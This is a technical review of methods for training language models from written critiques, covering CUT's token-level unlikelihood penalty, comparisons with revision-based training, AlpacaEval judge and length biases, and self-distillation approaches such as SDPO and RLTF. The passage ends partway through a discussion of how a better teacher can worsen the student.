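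### Why the penalty has to be selective

Xu and colleagues removed parts of CUT to see what each contributed. When they dropped the detection rule and applied the unlikelihood penalty to every token of a flawed answer, training failed to converge.

Most words in a flawed answer are not faulty. In the Python example, the opening bracket after `range` might have a probability of 0.99. The unlikelihood loss pushes a token down in proportion to its probability, so it would push the bracket down about two and a half times as hard as `+ 1`, which has a probability of 0.4. Good answers in the same data contain the same bracket, and training on them pushes it back up. This conflict is the most likely reason for the failure.

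*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, reports a similar problem with a baseline also called unlikelihood. The baseline raised the probability of preferred answers and lowered that of whole rejected ones, and it produced "generally meaningless responses" in summarization and dialogue. The paper attributes this to unconstrained minimisation of likelihood. The baseline minimises log p, which has no lower limit, while CUT's penalty shrinks to zero as p does, so the two failures may have different causes.

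Penalising every token can still work. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model only on its wrong answers, giving every token in them the same negative reward. With one try per problem, the model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 63.2 to 75.7 percent, close to the 76.3 percent reached with GRPO. With 256 tries per problem, it solved 96.9 percent, the same as before training, while GRPO lowered the figure to 95.5 percent.

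The difference probably comes from the shape of the penalty. Zhu and colleagues analyse a loss that minimises p itself, which pushes the token's logit down in proportion to p(1 − p). The table compares the strength of this push under the three losses.

| Token's probability p | Unlikelihood: p | Minimising p: p(1 − p) | Minimising log p: 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
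| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Minimising a token's probability, p, barely affects a bracket that the model predicts with p = 0.99, so this loss can be applied to a whole answer without destroying basic grammar. Unlikelihood pushes hardest on such high-probability tokens, so it needs a rule to protect them. Zhu and colleagues also trained on answers that the model had just written, so a mistake was no longer penalised once the model stopped making it.

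The bottom row of the last column shows a different danger. *SPS* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect" in reinforcement learning, in which penalising tokens that are already improbable hardly changes their probability but concentrates probability on the most probable token. Unlikelihood training pushes such tokens down only weakly, so CUT should be less affected.

Later methods that train without written critiques also penalise tokens selectively. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that penalising certain tokens in wrong answers makes correct answers less likely, and its method weakens the penalty on those tokens. *GAW-PO* (2026), which trains on preference pairs, similarly gives a rejected token a smaller weight if penalising it would work against learning from preferred answers. Both methods choose tokens by the side effects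 of penalising them, while CUT chooses them by their connection to the critique. The two criteria could complement each other, because a faulty token can still be risky to penalise.

In other ablations, Xu and colleagues removed one loss term at a time. Removing $L_1$ substantially lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and they concluded that the unlikelihood penalty helps prevent made-up claims. But removing $L_1$ also stops the model from imitating the sound parts of flawed answers, so the ablation doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. Within $L_2$, removing the good answers lowered AlpacaEval scores more than removing the flawed ones, so penalties and critiques did not replace ordinary examples of good answers.

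### Confident errors escape

The detection rule has a built-in blind spot. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a token can satisfy the rule only if

$$\lambda\, p_\theta(y_t \mid x, j^+, y_{<t}) < 1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p_\theta(y_t \mid x, j^+, y_{<t}) < \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

The limit is about 0.91 at λ = 1.1 and about 0.83 at λ = 1.2. If a faulty token's probability under false praise is at or above the limit, no critique, however clear, can get it flagged.

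In the Python example, most programmers would include n, so a well-trained model might give `+ 1` a probability of 0.95 under false praise. The rule would then put `+ 1` in U only if its probability under the true critique were above 1.045, which is impossible. The first sum in $L_1$ would therefore include `+ 1` as a word to imitate, and CUT would train the model to repeat the mistake the critique describes.

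The mistakes most likely to go undetected are therefore those the model makes most confidently, such as a widespread misconception or a convention that this user doesn't want. False praise can make this worse, because a model that is confident in the mistake will predict it as part of a satisfactory answer.

Lowering λ to 1 would remove the limit for any probability below 1, but the rule would then flag every token that became slightly more likely. Comparing odds instead of probabilities would be more sensitive near the top of the scale. If a token rises from 0.95 to 0.99, its probability grows by only 4 percent, but its odds grow from 19:1 to 99:1. Such a rule would have to ignore small changes in near-certain words like the bracket, so it would need its own tests.

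CUT can also miss errors that the critique leaves out. The flawed answer to the beef problem also says that James had 4 packs of 5 pounds each, when he had 5 packs of 4 pounds. The critique mentions only the missing multiplication, so the rule may well not flag the swapped numbers, and training would then reinforce them. Short critiques are common. In Scheurer and colleagues' 2023 study, annotators named only the most important shortcoming of each summary. A refiner might fix other faults while rewriting, but CUT trains the model to imitate any words it does not flag.

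### Faults that no single word carries

CUT can miss a fault that is spread across a whole answer. Suppose a critique describes a 100-word reply as condescending, and each word is 3 percent more likely given that critique than given false praise. The whole reply is then about 19 times as likely given the critique (1.03^100 ≈ 19). But each word's ratio of 1.03 is below the threshold of 1.1, so CUT would train the model to imitate the entire reply.

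CUT may also detect only the start of a fault. If an answer goes off topic in its second sentence, the first few words of that sentence may become much more likely under the critique. The words after them follow naturally from that change of topic, so they are about equally likely under either comment. CUT then penalises the first few words and trains the model to imitate the rest. This may do little harm if the penalty keeps the model from going off topic at all.

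Omissions are harder to handle because the rule can only flag words that are in the answer. Sometimes it can flag the word after the gap. If a Python function ends with `list(range(1, n))` without `return`, a critique that points this out could make `list` likelier at the start of that line. The rule could then flag `list`, and the model would probably choose `return` instead. But if a reply about a medicine lacks a safety warning, the only trace may be that the reply ends where the warning should have been. Penalising the ending would encourage the model to write more, without indicating what to write.

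The critic may also overlook the omission. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave model judges pairs of clinical notes, one intact and one with a single error. When the error was an addition or alteration, the judges scored the flawed note lower 79 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the judge's setup. For omissions, the range was 50 to 63 percent, where 50 is chance. The researchers attribute this to an omission leaving "no text to point at", which is also a problem for CUT.

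Models detect omissions better when they have something specific to look for. *AbsenceBench* (2025), which tests whether models can identify text deleted from a document, found that placeholders in the gaps improved performance substantially. A critic doesn't know where the gaps are, so Fox and colleagues had models list the facts from the consultation and look for each one in the note. One version flagged 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of the intact ones. Even when such a critique catches an omission, CUT still lacks the missing sentence to train on, which a revision can supply.

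## What the CUT experiments show against revision-based training

Xu and colleagues compared CUT with four other ways of training a model on critiques. Two of them rely on revisions. ILF trains the model to imitate the revised answer, and ILF-DPO trains it on preference pairs that rank the revision above the original. The other two, Forward Prediction and Hindsight, use only the original answer and its critique.

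In Forward Prediction, the model learns to write the answer and then the critique:

$$L_{\text{forward}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_\theta(j \mid x, y).$$

In Hindsight, the model reads the critique first and learns to write the answer it describes:

$$L_{\text{hindsight}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x, j).$$

The order of the critique and the answer matters when the answer is bad. In the Python example, Forward Prediction makes `+ 1` more likely given the bare prompt, which is all that users supply. The model also learns to add "Don't include n", but only after the faulty code. Hindsight makes `+ 1` more likely when the critique is in the input, and a developer can then ask for a good answer by putting praise there instead. CUT includes the Hindsight loss on flawed answers, so comparing CUT with Hindsight shows what the rest of CUT adds.

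### Scores from a base model and a chat model

The critiques came from Shepherd, a collection of human comments on answers to tasks such as maths word problems and commonsense questions. Xu and colleagues used 1,317 examples to train two versions of LLaMA2-13b, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta. The base version had only been pretrained, while Meta had already trained the chat version to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Their published scripts train the model for one pass through the data using LoRA, which adjusts small added matrices instead of all the weights.

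The CUT experiments evaluate models on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 mostly simple instructions. For each instruction, GPT-4 chooses between the trained model's answer and an answer from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model wins, so 50 percent means the two models are tied.

| Training method | From the base model | From the chat model |
|---|---|---|
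| CUT | 61.06% | 90.73% |
| ILF-DPO | 3.11% | 83.22% |
| ILF | 4.01% | 79.31% |

When training started from the base model, Hindsight reached a win rate of 10.22 percent, second to CUT's. The chat model's win rate before this training was 81.09 percent.

CUT ranked first whether training started from the base model or the chat model. After training on revisions, the base model lost nearly every comparison, and the chat model performed about the same as before.

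### Why a 51-point lead becomes 7.5 points

The paper's abstract highlights CUT's lead of 50.84 points over the best baseline. That baseline is Hindsight, and both methods start from the base model, so the figure doesn't compare CUT with revision-based training. When training starts from the chat model, the closest competitor is ILF-DPO, which CUT beats by 7.51 points.

Part of the drop is a ceiling effect, since a model that already wins 81 percent of comparisons can gain at most 19 points. But CUT's advantage is also much smaller on the chat model when measured in odds, which allow for the ceiling. Its odds of winning a comparison were about 14 times those of Hindsight when training started from the base model, and about twice those of ILF-DPO when training started from the chat model.

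The better explanation is that a base model can't yet act as ILF's refiner. When asked for a revision, it may continue the text in some other way, and ILF then trains it to imitate the result. The original ILF experiments avoided this problem by using InstructGPT or a refiner trained on human repairs. The 4.01 percent therefore measures ILF without the capable refiner it depends on.

CUT doesn't need a refiner, a model that revises answers using critiques. The model being trained only has to assign probabilities to an existing answer, which even a base model can do, and it also learns directly from the good answers in Shepherd. This helps developers who have critiques but no model able to act on them, though few are in that position because they can usually have another model write the revisions. A fairer test starting from the base model would give ILF revisions written by a capable refiner.

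The chat model can revise, so its results are more useful for comparing the two approaches. Training on revisions had no clear effect on this model. With 805 comparisons, a win rate near 80 percent has a standard error of about 1.4 points. ILF's fall of 1.8 points and ILF-DPO's gain of 2.1 are each about one standard error of the difference. CUT's lead over ILF-DPO is more than four standard errors, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain it. This rough calculation treats the two win rates as independent and leaves out variation between training runs, which could be larger.

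The revisions may have done so little because the chat model did not write the answers in Shepherd, so their faults were not necessarily ones it would make. Its revisions may have been no better than what it would have written from scratch, in which case imitating them would teach it nothing. The same mismatch applies to CUT, yet it still gained 9.6 points.

Xu and colleagues also tested the models without a GPT-4 judge. CUT raised scores on TruthfulQA, where the model ranked given answers instead of writing its own. It also did better than training on revisions in a summarization test scored by word overlap with reference summaries. A model can't raise its TruthfulQA score by writing longer answers, so that result counts against the idea that CUT only taught a style that GPT-4 rates highly. However, a model can get better at ranking answers without writing better ones.

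### Larger and newer models

CUT only slightly improved the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2-chat and the newer Llama 3-8B. These gains are about the same size as the standard errors that AlpacaEval's developers list for strong models, which are 1.1 points for a model that wins 88.4 percent of comparisons and 0.7 points for one that wins 95.3 percent.

The test may have left too little room for a larger gain. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a win rate of 94.5 percent for the 70-billion-parameter chat model with no extra training. Halving its remaining losses would add less than 3 points. The small gains therefore don't show whether CUT keeps working on better models. A stronger opponent would make the test more informative.

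### Critiques of the model's own answers

In the online experiments, the chat model trained over several rounds on GPT-4's critiques of its answers. Its win rate was 89.75 percent after the first round, rose to 91.68 percent in later rounds, and then fell.

Xu and colleagues write that the first online round beat offline training, but in their table offline training scores higher, at 90.73 percent. That difference, about 1 point, is within the noise. Even the best online score is less than 1 point above the offline one, and picking the best of several rounds tends to inflate the online result.

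These figures are therefore weak evidence that online critiques work better than offline ones. The two conditions also differed in who wrote the critiques (people for Shepherd, GPT-4 for the online rounds) and in the instructions. A cleaner test would have GPT-4 critique both the chat model's and another model's answers to the same instructions, then train on each set separately.

The online scores are harder to trust because GPT-4 both wrote the critiques used for training and judged the final answers. AlpacaEval's developers warn that a judge model may favour models fine-tuned on its own outputs. Training on GPT-4's critiques is not quite the same as imitating its answers, but the model could still learn GPT-4's preferences. This is less of a problem for the offline result because people wrote the Shepherd critiques.

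The CUT experiments also tested an AI judge, a model trained on existing critiques, in place of GPT-4. A judge trained on 5,000 critiques helped the model improve, while one trained on 3,000 barely did. Five thousand is nearly four times the number of Shepherd examples that brought the chat model to 90.73 percent when it was trained on them directly. Training a critic therefore makes sense only if it will critique many more answers than it was trained on.

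### Critiques against preference pairs

Xu and colleagues conclude that critiques have more potential than rewards. They base this on a comparison of CUT and DPO that used 1,000 instructions, with four answers each, from UltraFeedback, a large collection of model answers with scores and comments written by GPT-4. DPO learned from the scores and CUT from the comments.

CUT did badly with the original comments, which mostly praise the answers. Its detection rule compares the true critique with false praise, and the two are nearly the same when the true critique is mostly praise. For example, a comment might call an answer clear and well organised but add that one date is wrong. If the wrong date has a probability of 0.30 given this comment and 0.28 given false praise (both figures are invented), the ratio is 1.07. This is below the threshold of 1.1, so CUT would train the model to repeat the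 wrong date.

The researchers then re-annotated the same 4,000 answers with critiques that named only faults, and CUT did better than DPO. This is good evidence that the kind of critique matters to CUT, but weaker evidence that critiques are better than scores, because CUT received new feedback that DPO did not. A fair comparison would also have trained DPO on the new critic's rankings of the answers.

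Ivison and colleagues got much more from DPO. They used it to train their 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model on a filtered version of UltraFeedback, and its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 78.9 to 89.5 percent. That is a gain of 10.6 points, slightly more than the 9.6 CUT gained from the chat model. They made three passes through a dataset much larger than 1,000 instructions. Their starting model had also learned only from example answers, so it may have had more to gain from preferences than LLaMA2-chat, which had already been through RLHF. They note that DPO needed a very low learning rate to be stable, so an unsuitable learning rate could make it look weak.

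The DPO results are also flawed. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) reports that training the same kind of Tülu 2 model with DPO on UltraFeedback improved every test score but made answers 40 to 45 percent longer. Answers from Llama 3-8B-Instruct, which had more prior training, stayed the same length. UltraFeedback also contains prompts from TruthfulQA, so Ivison and colleagues left out that test for any model trained on UltraFeedback.

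### Longer answers and the GPT-4 judge

The example answers printed in the CUT paper suggest that CUT made the model's answers longer, which matters because GPT-4 tends to choose the longer answer. AlpacaEval reports that when two answers differed by more than 30 characters, its GPT-4 judge preferred the longer one 68 percent of the time. Human annotators did so nearly as often, 64 percent of the time.

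GPT-4's judgments can diverge further from people's once developers start optimising for them. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of GPT-4 Turbo against itself, which gives a 50 percent win rate by definition. The win rate fell to 22.9 percent when the model was told to be as concise as possible and rose to 64.3 percent when it was asked for as much detail as possible, although its knowledge and skill were unchanged. This later edition of AlpacaEval used a different judge and opponent from the CUT experiments, so the swing may not be the same size there, but it is several times CUT's lead over ILF-DPO.

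*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) attributes the preference for longer answers mainly to the extra information they contain. Readers may want that information, so the preference isn't entirely a mistake. The paper also includes a case in which GPT-4 chose a wordy answer and people chose the concise one.

Dubois and colleagues correct for length with a regression. They model the probability that model m beats the opponent b on instruction x as

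$$\sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right),$$

where θ is a model's general strength, ℓ is the length of its answer and s is the standard deviation of the difference in length. The last term allows for instructions that suit one model better than the other. The tanh function levels off, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from further padding. Once they have fitted the model, they set the length term to zero and calculate the win rate again, which estimates what would happen if both answers were equally long.

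The correction can erase a large lead. An open model whose answers averaged 2,616 characters beat GPT-4 Turbo 34.9 percent of the time, while an earlier GPT-4 averaging 1,140 characters did so 15.8 percent of the time. After the correction, the figures were 30.0 and 30.2 percent. The correction also raised the rankings' correlation with those from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

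Applying the same correction to the answers from CUT, ILF and ILF-DPO would show how much of the 7.5-point lead comes from length. Xu and colleagues have released a CUT model, so anyone can run this check on CUT's answers. Length is unlikely to explain the whole result from the base model, where a method that wins 4 percent of comparisons probably gives answers with more basic faults.

Win rates also depend on the opponent. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model has a win rate of 78.9 percent on the original AlpacaEval, where the opponent is text-davinci-003, and 5.0 percent on the second version, where it is GPT-4 Turbo. A 91 percent win rate against text-davinci-003 therefore doesn't show that a model is among the best, even by 2024 standards.

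### A higher score without CUT

Ivison and colleagues also tested LLaMA2-chat-13b without extra training and found that it won 91.4 percent of comparisons on the original AlpacaEval. Xu and colleagues reported 81.09 percent for the same model. The higher figure is above CUT's offline score of 90.73 and within 0.3 points of CUT's best online score.

The cause of the 10-point difference is unclear. AlpacaEval did not fix which version of GPT-4 acts as the judge, so the two teams may have used different ones; Ivison and colleagues used the June 2023 version throughout. The prompt format could also matter. Xu and colleagues' instructions for using their model put each request into a template from Stanford's Alpaca project, while Meta trained LLaMA2-chat with its own format. If LLaMA2-chat also answered in the Alpaca template before CUT training, some of CUT's gain may come from the model getting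 used to that template. However, the model would have had the same chance to adapt during ILF training, which produced no gain, and this counts against the template being the full explanation.

The comparison between CUT and ILF still holds if both were tested under the same conditions. The gain over the untrained model is less certain. CUT might add little or nothing to LLaMA2-chat in the setup where the original model scored 91.4 percent. Testing both the original and CUT-trained models in that setup would show whether there is a gain.

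A limited search found no independent replication of these results and no later study that compares CUT with training on revisions. *FaGeL* (2024), a paper on AI agents that learn from people in physical settings, describes CUT as a possible way to use human comments, which is not evidence that the method works. The estimate of CUT's advantage over revisions therefore rests on experiments by CUT's developers.

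### CUT and Constitutional AI

The AlpacaEval scores can't be compared with the harmlessness Elo scores for Constitutional AI. The Elo scores compare Anthropic's models only with one another, in conversations meant to provoke harmful responses. AlpacaEval uses ordinary instructions, and its developers state that it does not evaluate safety. The two evaluations also have no common opponent, so scores on one scale can't be converted to the other.

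The two tests can also reward opposite behaviour. A short refusal to help someone get into a neighbour's wifi would do well on harmlessness, but a model that refused ordinary requests in the same way would lose on AlpacaEval. Unlike Constitutional AI, CUT did not start from a model that readily gave harmful answers. Ivison and colleagues found that LLaMA2-chat-13b, before any further training, produced no toxic output on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text about social groups.

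To compare the two methods directly, researchers would train two copies of the same helpful-only model, one with CUT and one on revisions, using the same critiques of the model's harmful answers. The same people would then rate both copies for harm and helpfulness. CUT might have trouble here because the fault in a harmful answer is often the decision to help at all, and such an answer contains no refusal to imitate.

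## Teaching a model to answer as if it had already read the critique

CUT makes faulty words less likely without indicating what should replace them. Training on revisions supplies the replacement, but a capable model or a person has to write it. Self-distillation avoids both problems by using the same model as student and teacher. The student receives only the prompt, while the teacher also receives a critique of the student's answer. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's, so the model learns to answer as if it had already read the critique.

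This training works only if the model can use the critique. If its predictions stay the same after it reads "Don't include n", training it to match those predictions without the critique won't teach it anything.

### Re-scoring the original answer

Hübotter and colleagues introduced self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) in January 2026. The teacher's input contains the prompt, the feedback j and an instruction to solve the problem correctly. If another attempt at the same problem succeeded, the input includes that solution too. The teacher does not write a new answer. SDPO runs the student's original answer through the model again and compares the two sets of predictions at every position:

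$$L_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \bar p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, j, y_{<t})\big).$$

The bar means that training treats the teacher's predictions as fixed. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by learning to ignore the feedback, which would make the two distributions equal.

The gradient of this loss has the same form as in reinforcement learning, with a separate advantage for each possible next token v:

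$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{p_\theta(v \mid x, j, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose the model has written `list(range(1, n` and must choose the next token. In this invented example, reading the critique "Don't include n" lowers the probability of `+ 1` from 0.40 to 0.05 and raises that of the closing bracket from 0.55 to 0.90. The advantages are about −2.1 and 0.5, so training makes `+ 1` less likely and the closing bracket more likely. If the probability of `range` changes from 0.80 to 0.79, its advantage is only about −0.01. Hübotter and colleagues saw this pattern when they ran the example on Qwen3-8B. The critique changed the model's predictions at the error and had almost no effect elsewhere.

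Unlike GRPO, SDPO can learn from a failure without a success to compare it with. It requires an extra pass over existing text, which is much faster than generating new text. To save memory, the researchers compare the student's 100 most likely tokens at each position individually and treat the rest as one group.

The teacher shares the student's weights, so its errors can compound. Hübotter and colleagues make the teacher change more slowly, either by making its weights a moving average of the student's or by mixing it with the initial model. They also replace the KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and has an upper limit, so one extreme disagreement can't dominate the loss. On programming problems, accuracy with an unrestrained teacher peaked at 36.1 percent before training diverged. A frozen teacher gave 48.8 percent,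 a moving average 49.3 and mixing with the initial model 50.6. Letting the teacher improve therefore added little, and most of the benefit came from keeping it stable.

### The same comparison as CUT, with the sign reversed

SDPO and CUT both locate faults by keeping the answer fixed and changing the text that comes before it. CUT penalises a token when

$$\log \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, j^-, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, j^+, y_{<t})} > \log \lambda,$$

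where $j^-$ is the true critique and $j^+$ is false praise. SDPO penalises a token when

$$\log \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, j, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} < 0.$$

The signs differ because the two methods use different instructions. CUT's instruction requires an answer that fits the critique, so a critique describing an error makes that error more likely. SDPO's instruction requires a correct answer, so the same critique makes the error less likely.

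SDPO's version can detect the confident errors that CUT's rule misses. If a critique lowers the probability of `+ 1` from 0.95 to 0.30, SDPO gives the token an advantage of −1.15. SDPO also makes little change to tokens whose probabilities the critique barely changes, whereas CUT trains the model to imitate every word it does not flag.

Feedback-conditional policies, which researchers developed in 2025, are closer to CUT's reading of a critique. Like Hindsight, they train a model to produce the answer that a given comment describes. At deployment, the developer puts favourable feedback in the input. By Bayes' rule, the ideal model then follows

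$$p(y \mid x, j) \propto p(y \mid x)\, p(j \mid x, y),$$

so asking for praise favours the answers that the critic would probably praise. If 40 percent of a model's answers are good, and the critic praises 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones, then about 86 percent of the praised answers are good. Hübotter and colleagues describe the difference as one between treating feedback as a goal and treating it as evidence about what happened. A feedback-conditional policy still needs the comment at test time, while an SDPO model needs only the prompt.

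### What SDPO gained, and where GRPO won

The main test used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems, with error messages and failed test cases as feedback. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 27.9 percent to 48.8 percent with SDPO and to 41.2 percent with GRPO. SDPO also matched GRPO's final score after generating a quarter as many answers.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that training and evaluation used the same 131 problems. Training used only half of the test cases, so the model could not pass the rest by fitting the ones it had seen. But the score does not show how the model would do on problems it had not trained on.

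Another experiment helps isolate the effect of the feedback by varying the teacher's input. The student reached 39.9 percent after 60 training steps when the teacher's input included only error output, and 42.6 percent when it included only a correct solution from another of the student's attempts. Including both raised the result to 48.3 percent, nearly 6 points more than with the solutions alone. Adding the student's failed attempt to both lowered the result to 44.5 percent, because the teacher became biased towards repeating that attempt.

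Hübotter and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on correct answers written by the initial teacher, a method close to ILF. It reached 42.7 percent, despite requiring twice as many generated answers, and lowered average scores on three unrelated tests slightly more than SDPO did. On these problems, re-scoring the model's own answer worked better than imitating a corrected one.

The other experiments, on four sciences and tool use, used correct attempts in place of written feedback, so they provide little evidence about learning from critiques. SDPO averaged 70.2 percent and GRPO 66.6. After five hours of training, GRPO still scored higher in three of the ten comparisons: biology with Qwen3-8B (59.9 against 56.8 percent), biology with Olmo3-7B (55.8 against 52.8), and tool use with Olmo3-7B (65.0 against 62.1).

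Not all of these losses recurred when Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) reran SDPO on the science questions in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*. Qwen3-8B scored 63.6 percent in biology, above the GRPO figure, but its materials science score fell from 78.4 to 75.9 percent, below GRPO. The Olmo3 result in biology was almost unchanged. Differences of a few points on one subject should therefore carry little weight.

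Model size matters more consistently. SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with the size of the Qwen3 model, and with the older Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO. A small model uses feedback less well, so it is a worse teacher. For Qwen3-0.6B, a weighted average of the two methods' advantages, with 90 percent of the weight on GRPO's, worked better than SDPO alone.

But the teacher does not have to solve the problem itself. Hübotter and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on one hard problem at a time, updating it after each batch of failures. On nine very hard problems, this training found a solution within 2,750 attempts 53.2 percent of the time, while repeated sampling did so 41.5 percent of the time and a long conversation containing the feedback did so 35.6 percent of the time. The initial teacher's accuracy was zero on 78 percent of the hard problems in this experiment. It could still use an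 error message to make a particular mistake less likely, and many such corrections eventually produced a solution.

### Distilling the second attempt

Song and colleagues take a different route in reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF), published in February 2026. The model writes a first answer y, reads a critique and writes a revision ŷ. Training then changes the probability of the revision given the prompt alone, in the direction

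$$\big(R(x,\hat y) - \bar R_{\text{first}}\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x),$$

where R is the reward and $\bar R_{\text{first}}$ is the average reward of the first answers. A revision that beats this average becomes more likely, and one that falls short becomes less likely.

In the experiments, subtracting the average reward of the first answers gave clearly better results than the usual choice of subtracting the average reward of the revisions. If 95 percent of revisions succeed, then in about two-thirds of groups of eight all of them succeed. With the usual choice, every advantage in those groups is zero and the model learns nothing from them, though its first answers may still be mostly wrong. If 25 percent of the first answers are right, subtracting their average gives each correct revision an advantage of 0.75, which shrinks only as the first answers improve.

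Song and colleagues also leave out a standard correction. The revisions come from a model that has read the critique, so an unbiased estimate would weight each one by its probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. This ratio is a product over tokens, so if each token in a 200-token revision is 5 percent less likely without the critique, the weight is about 0.00004. Such weights vary so much between revisions that they made training unstable, and the researchers found that accepting some bias worked better.

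Fine-tuning only on correct revisions, as ILF does for code, also did worse than this method. It doesn't use failed revisions, and it gives a correct revision the same weight whether the first answers were usually right or usually wrong.

### Predicting the critique

The other arm of RLTF trains the model to write the critique it is about to receive. It keeps the ordinary reward for both turns and adds the loss

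$$\lambda\big(-\log p_\theta(j \mid x, y)\big),$$

where λ sets the weight of the prediction task. The answer y is fixed in this term, so the loss never directly makes an answer more or less likely. Any benefit has to come through the weights that answering and critiquing share.

Song and colleagues argue that learning to predict critiques helps most when success is rare. On Binary Matrix, a puzzle about grids of zeros and ones, the starting model was right 0.1 percent of the time. With reward alone, it would have about one success to learn from in every 1,000 attempts, while every failure comes with a critique to predict. Their mathematical analysis supports this argument for an idealised model early in training, where critiques improve parts of the internal representation that reward barely affects.

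The table gives scores on the first answer, when the model has seen no critique. The first seven rows are percentages, and the last two are marks out of 10 from model judges. The training dataset is in brackets.

| Test | Start | GRPO, one turn | GRPO, two turns | Feedback Descent | Distil second attempt | Predict critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 5.5 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
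| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 0.5 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 3.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 41.5 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME24 (DAPO) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 42.4 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME24 (DeepMath) | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| LitBench | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
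| WritingBench | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

The gains are very large on puzzles, where the training and test problems are of the same kind, and much smaller in mathematics. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so score differences of a point or two there mean little.

Two-turn GRPO generally does little for first answers, but on Binary Matrix it reached 95.0 percent, within 3 points of the new methods. Single-turn GRPO had almost no successes to learn from on this task. A likely explanation is that critiques led to correct second attempts, and what the model learned from those also improved its first attempts. If so, ordinary reinforcement learning can learn from critiques when their main contribution is to get learning started.

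It is unclear whether the jump to 95 percent on Binary Matrix came from the critique's content or from having a second try, because Song and colleagues report the test with bare verdicts in place of critiques only for Knights and Knaves and MATH500. On MATH500, critiques beat verdicts under both two-turn GRPO and self-distillation.

Feedback Descent, which edits text without changing the model's weights, did well only on the stories in LitBench. On WritingBench, which also covers other kinds of writing, it scored below the starting model. GEPA, a prompt-optimisation method from 2025, also stores its lessons as text. A model reads records of earlier attempts, works out what went wrong and rewrites the instructions. People can read, edit or delete these lessons without access to the weights. But instructions can only draw on skills the model already has, which may be why Feedback Descent improved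 performance on the puzzles so little.

### Prediction and distillation in agents

In October 2026, Guo, Liu and colleagues combined critique prediction with SDPO in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*. They trained agents for customer service and for tasks across several apps. The feedback was the environment's response to each action, such as a tool's output, so it described the action's consequences but included no judgment of them.

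With SDPO alone, the share of customer-service tasks that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in four tries rose only from 27.2 to 30.4 percent. In a separate comparison, adding feedback prediction raised the student's success rate from 29.4 to 38.7 percent, while GRPO with task rewards reached 33.3 percent. The teacher improved even more, from 30.1 to 46.7 percent. Without prediction training, the teacher had gained almost nothing from seeing a tool's output, so it had little to pass on to the student.

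The experiment also tests Xu and colleagues' objection that learning to write critiques need not improve answers. When Guo and colleagues trained the model only to predict feedback, its success rate fell to 20.1 percent, below the untrained model's. On the app tasks, it fell from 16.7 to 5.5 percent. At least with this kind of feedback, learning to predict it helped only when the model was also trained with an objective that improved its actions.

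Giving SDPO's teacher more information did not always help. When it received the correct outcomes and explicit success or failure labels, the success rate fell from 30.4 to 22.5 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 36.8 to 30.6 percent for the larger Qwen3-8B.

### Why a better teacher can make the student worse

In June 2026, Agrawal and colleagues proved that SDPO's objective can lower a student's average reward even when the teacher's is higher. Their argument uses three possible answers with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The table illustrates this with invented probabilities and a small idealised update. The last two columns give the change in percentage points.

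| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | Change with SDPO's KL loss | Change with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 1% | 60% | +0.6 | +5.9 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 79% | 10% | −4.4 | −6.9 |
| Bad | 0 | 20% | 30% | +3.8 | +1.0 |

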